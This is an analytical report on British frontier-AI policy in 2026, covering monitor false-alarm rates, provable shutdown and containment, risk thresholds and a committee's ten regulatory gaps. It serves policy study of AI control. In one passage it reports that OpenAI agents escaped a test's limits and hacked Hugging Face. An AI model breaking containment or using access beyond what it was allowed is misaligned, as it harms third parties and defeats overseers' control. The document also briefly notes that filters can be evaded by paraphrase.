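Burnham used the word "always" in its everyday sense. Read literally, it would mean that only a proof could establish his principle, since no finite number of tests could. His remark that self-improving AI might develop in ways that we can't "guarantee we could control" also suggests that reading. A regulator could not check a company against the principle as he stated it. The first guardrail is more precise, and it combines three requirements that need different kinds of evidence.

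The first, that AI does what people want, raises the specification problem again. A company can test whether users are satisfied or whether a model follows a written policy, but a proof would need a precise definition of what people want, and nobody has one.

Whether people can tell when AI is going wrong is a matter for testing. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of an agent's harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of its harmless ones, and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. In a million actions, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 102 would be real. A person who had to investigate them all might soon start dismissing them without checking. A rule on control would therefore need to limit false alarms as well as missed harms, and somebody would have to check that the people on duty could keep up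 with the alarms.

Stepping in is the part most open to proof. A specification might require that if an authorised person orders a stop at any time *t*, no copy of the model is running in the data centre at *t* + 10 seconds. Engineers could try to prove that the software managing the computers meets this requirement, given a model of how the hardware and network behave. The proof would hold even if the AI system tried to keep running, as long as it could not change that software or the hardware underneath.

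Such a proof would cover the off switch at only one data centre. It would not cover a copy of the model on someone else's machine, and Narayan had acknowledged in his October speech that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". Even a perfect switch would be useless unless someone noticed the problem and ordered a shutdown.

Burnham stated "humans must always retain control" as a principle. Officials could turn much of it into tests and a small but valuable part into proofs. They could not yet test or prove whether a very capable system would do what people want, which was what worried AISI most about stronger models.

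### Reynolds's case against a law

Six days after Burnham's evidence, Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, argued against a British law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reported Reynolds's interview with the BBC on 6 December. He feared that Britain could lose "access to the frontier models" if it took a legal step. He said that no country could pass such a law on its own and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

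His concern had some basis. The models come from abroad, and Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. That access is useful because it helps the government learn what the tools can do before criminals do. The institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

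There is less evidence on how much a law would reduce access to models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. If the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference, a similar law might affect another 4 releases in every 100. Other European rules probably explain some of it, and a delay of a few weeks is much less serious than losing a model. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 per cent must have other causes.

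According to Constantin, Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers the claim that one country can't act alone. Britain sets safety rules for imported cars without controlling the factories that make them, and could make independent testing a condition of sale for AI. The worry about access partly remains, because a developer that dislikes the condition can stay away. How many would do so depends on the condition. Companies that already let AISI test their models would find a testing duty fairly easy to meet, but a duty to prove a general-purpose model safe would keep all of them out.

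Others who wanted testing before release did not necessarily want a law. Constantin notes that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called that week for such testing to become the norm. A norm could leave the decision with the companies, which is roughly the position Reynolds defended.

Reynolds and Narayan did not strictly contradict each other, but their positions were in tension. "We will legislate wherever necessary" leaves room to decide that a law isn't necessary, and a power to order tests for the sake of essential services is different from a duty to test every model before release. But if Smith is right about the clause, the government was asking Parliament for power to make foreign developers test their models while its business secretary warned that legal duties could drive those developers away. The power carries the same risk as a general duty. Ministers may have meant to use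 the clause only against a few suppliers of critical infrastructure, which would pose little danger to access, or they may not have settled how far they wanted to go.

If Reynolds is right, an international agreement is the main route left to any binding standard for frontier models. Dalrymple had hoped for a similar consensus in the original plan, but ARIA judged it less likely in May 2026, about six months before Burnham called for the Manchester Compact. AISI was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The guardrails Burnham had set out would let independent experts check how developers manage risk, and a developer could try to satisfy them with tests alone.

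## The safety evidence that officials and MPs asked developers to produce

In autumn 2026, AISI and a committee of MPs each described what frontier AI developers should do to make their systems safer. AISI's October paper let companies choose whether to adopt the practices it wanted. In November, the MPs reported that Britain might need new laws and listed missing safety evidence among the gaps to fill. Both used words that can sound mathematical, such as "formal", "verification" and "proof", but apparently in their everyday senses. The MPs' call to define how much risk is acceptable could matter more to provable safety, because it would be very hard to show with tests alone that a system meets a low numerical limit.

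### AISI's voluntary practices

At the United Nations, Burnham promised to work towards standards for the most capable AI systems. He wanted companies to develop these systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute then published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute wrote that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks and overseeing it, and that risks were emerging earlier, while models were still in development. It called for new technical practices and controls to deal with both problems.

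An evaluation shortly before release can't prevent an accident that happens earlier, inside the developer's own test environment. In its September letter to Narayan, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described such an accident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The committee asked how confident the government was that developers' evaluations before deployment were robust enough.

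AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hoped to help establish best practice that could later inform "formal technical standards". "Formal" here means official, as when a standards body agrees and publishes a text, so such a standard can consist entirely of tests and record-keeping.

For one of these practices to become binding, developers would have to try it, a standards body would have to write it into a standard, and Parliament or a regulator would have to give it legal weight. AISI can advise at each stage but can't make any of these decisions. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI relies on developers' goodwill even for access to their models, which may be one reason for the mild wording.

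AISI did not mention mathematical proof when it explained what the practices were for. Even a recommendation to use proofs would not have reached level 2 on the five-level scale, for the same reason that the 2024 assurance guide did not.

Tests are closer to becoming a standard than formal guarantees are. In July, a network of public AI institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. Governments that want an international standard soon would find it easier to build on this guidance than to start with formal guarantees.

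### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, began its inquiry with a hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why safety concerns had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind followed, and then AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). ARIA was not on any of the three panels the committee described, so the agency funding most of the British work on guarantees had no obvious chance to argue for them that day.

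The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), four weeks later and published it on 18 November. The MPs praised AISI but thought voluntary cooperation was not enough, because a company could still keep a new model from the institute until launch, stay quiet about an incident, or carry on when officials judged a model less safe than it did. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release, the company can still release it.

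The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Formal proof could help with some of them, as the last column suggests, although the MPs did not list the lack of it as a gap.

| Gap | What the committee found missing or inadequate | What a formal proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| I | Definitions of acceptable harms, and risk thresholds | Nothing directly, but a quantitative guarantee needs both |
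| II | Legal powers to obtain access to models | Nothing |
| III | Independent verification of safety claims | Outsiders can check a proof without repeating the search for it |
| IV | Controls on training, containment and a company's own use of a model before release | Assurance about containment software, which has fairly precise requirements |
| V | Safety evidence before release | One possible kind of evidence |
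| VI | Compulsory incident reporting | Nothing, though the reports could improve world models |
| VII | Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Assurance that a shutdown command works in a particular data centre |
| VIII | Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Very little, because users can retrain a released model and the proof may then no longer apply |
| IX | Liability and redress | A written specification could help a court decide what a developer had promised |
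| X | Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

The committee thought a combination of five approaches might be needed: targeted laws and regulation for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

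The committee's economic argument was close to the one ministers had made since 2024, that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. But the committee used it to support legal powers, while ministers had mostly used it to support research, testing and a voluntary assurance market.

### What "safety-proof evidence" means

In its summary, the committee described gap V as the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". This probably means any kind of evidence that a model is safe, not specifically the mathematical guarantees associated with ARIA's work, since the committee headed its full discussion of the gap "Pre-release safety evidence", without the word "proof".

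The "independent verification" in gap III means that someone outside the company checks the company's claims, for example by rerunning tests, inspecting records or interviewing staff. This, too, is different from formal verification.

OpenAI proposed a broader kind of safety evidence in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks before AISI's paper. It wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. This would apply earlier than the evidence MPs asked for, which concerns release. Ideally, OpenAI said, the documents would amount to safety cases. It called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

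That difficulty affects proofs as well as tests. An aircraft maker can reuse much of a safety argument when it modifies a wing, since the physics stays the same, but a more capable AI model may behave in ways that the previous model's safety case did not cover. A proof about the software that contains the model can still hold after the upgrade if it does not rely on assumptions about the model's abilities.

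A safety case can include a proof as one piece of evidence, so a rule requiring safety cases would allow formal methods without demanding them. OpenAI was also working on a framework to codify its own practices. If the companies write the rules for safety cases, they will decide how much a proof counts, which is one reason to want the independent checks in gap III.

The developer is also the only party that could supply most of this evidence. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot doesn't have the model's parameters or training records, so it could not prove much about the model even if it hired the right experts. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) made the related argument that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that responsibility should rest with those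 best able to prevent harm.

### How a numerical limit would create demand for proof

Gap I combines defining the harms, which is the first step in writing a specification, with deciding how much risk is acceptable, which sets the threshold for a quantitative safety guarantee. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

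A threshold could be based on an ability rather than a probability, with extra safeguards required once a model can carry out a certain dangerous task. Tests are fairly good at detecting abilities. If a model that has the ability would succeed in half its attempts, it would fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. A few careful trials are therefore informative, as long as the model is really trying and the testers know how to get the best out of it, so thresholds like this create little demand for proof.

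A limit on the probability of a disaster is much harder to test. Suppose the government allows a model at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of giving decisive help with a mass-casualty attack, and 1,000 requests a year come from people who want to carry out such an attack and are capable of it. To stay within the limit, the model can give that help in at most about one in a million of those requests. As with the grid controller, showing this by testing would take about three million attempts without a failure.

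A developer might try to reach the figure by testing two safeguards separately. If the model produces a harmful reply in at most one in 1,000 attempts, and a monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of those replies, the two together seem to let through at most one harmful reply per million attempts. Supporting each claim takes only about 3,000 tests without a failure.

As with the layered safeguards discussed earlier, the multiplication works only if the model's own safeguards and the monitor fail independently. To check this, the developer must test the monitor on 3,000 harmful replies that got past the model's safeguards. At one per 1,000 attempts, collecting them takes three million attempts, so the shortcut doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

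A proof that covers every input avoids this problem. If engineers have proved that the software around an AI agent never opens an unauthorised connection, it doesn't matter how the agent was tricked. This seems the strongest argument that a numerical threshold would make formal methods more valuable.

The threshold would have this effect only if the developer had to show that it met the limit. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to three in 10,000, and the upper figure is 300 times a limit of one in a million. A regulator that had to prove a breach before stopping a release couldn't do so with these results, so the developer could go ahead. Requiring the developer to demonstrate compliance would prevent the release and give it a strong reason to look for better evidence. Gap V matters because requiring evidence before release would put the burden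 of proof on the developer.

A strict limit would also show how much proofs depend on their assumptions. Suppose a developer proves that the risk is one in a million, but the regulator is only 99 per cent sure that the specification and world model are right. If they are wrong, the regulator thinks the risk could be one in 1,000. The overall risk could then be 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the assumptions. A regulator enforcing a numerical limit would therefore probably have to ask for tests of the world model as well as a proof.

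The committee's concern about irreversible release suggests that one risk limit would not suit every model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, perhaps within a month of discovering a problem. If it publishes the model's parameters, people may keep using the model for ten years. The permitted risk per year would then have to be 120 times lower to keep the total risk the same. Openly released models therefore need the strongest evidence, but a proof about them is the least likely to stay valid. The committee noted that Chinese developers were increasingly releasing models this way, and that most of the leading developers were in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

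People can agree on how much risk is acceptable without agreeing on how much there is. The House of Commons Library's *AI safety* (2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. That disagreement is a reasonable objection to putting any number on these risks, as is the possibility that a company could pick favourable assumptions and produce an impressive figure that means very little. But a company that had to justify its figure would also have to state its assumptions, which others could then challenge.

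A numerical limit on the outcome would also fit the committee's wish for more flexible regulation, because it can stay the same while the accepted ways of meeting it change. A rule that lists approved tests, by contrast, goes out of date as models change. Under a numerical limit, formal proof could become an accepted method without a new Act.

### The specification that nobody can write yet

The main objection to all this is the specification problem. It arises because frontier AI, as the committee observed, serves many purposes rather than one.

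Developers publish model specifications, which describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. These are much looser than the specifications used in proofs, but even they are hard to write well. In November, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found that little independent guidance existed and listed eight open problems. If experts are still working out how to state the desired behaviour in English, a complete mathematical version is probably some way off.

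Part of the difficulty is that harm often depends on who is asking. Suppose 10,000 people send a chatbot the same question about a toxic chemical, and one of them means to poison somebody. A specification based only on the text must treat every request alike. Forbidding the answer would deny it to 9,999 people with good reasons for asking, while permitting it would help the poisoner. A better specification would have to account for who is asking and what they will do next.

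Engineers could make the problem easier by banning a fixed list of words or formulas, and they could probably prove that a filter enforces the list. But a user could get the same information in a paraphrase, so even a sound proof would offer little protection.

The objection is much weaker for gaps IV and VII. The committee wanted "enforceable containment", and engineers can specify containment and shutdown fairly exactly. A regulator could set a low limit on the chance that an agent breaks out of its container, and a developer could use a proof to help meet it. The limit on harmful advice would still have to rest on tests, monitoring and judgement, and be loose enough for that evidence to support.

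A risk threshold would probably not make provable safety the standard for frontier AI as a whole. It could make proof the natural form of evidence for a few components, mainly those that confine the model or switch it off. But if the threshold for the model's own behaviour were too strict for tests to show compliance, it would amount to a ban, which would conflict with the committee's wish for AI to spread through the economy.

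### The government's reply

The government has not yet formally replied to the business committee. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says ministers have two months to respond to its own report. The same deadline would make the reply to the business committee due around 18 January 2027.

By then, Burnham had answered part of the report in person. On 30 November, the prime minister said that the independent experts in his third guardrail might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This arrangement is close to gap III. Byrne told him that his principles echoed many in the committee's report.

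Byrne also complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Embedded experts might see the full version, but the public would still depend on their judgement. A proof would have the same problem, because outsiders who can't read the specification don't know what the developer has proved.

Burnham did not propose a numerical limit on risk or a legal duty to produce evidence before release. Less than a week later, Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Ministers could still publish risk thresholds as guidance, but without a duty to meet them, companies would have much less reason to pay for a proof.
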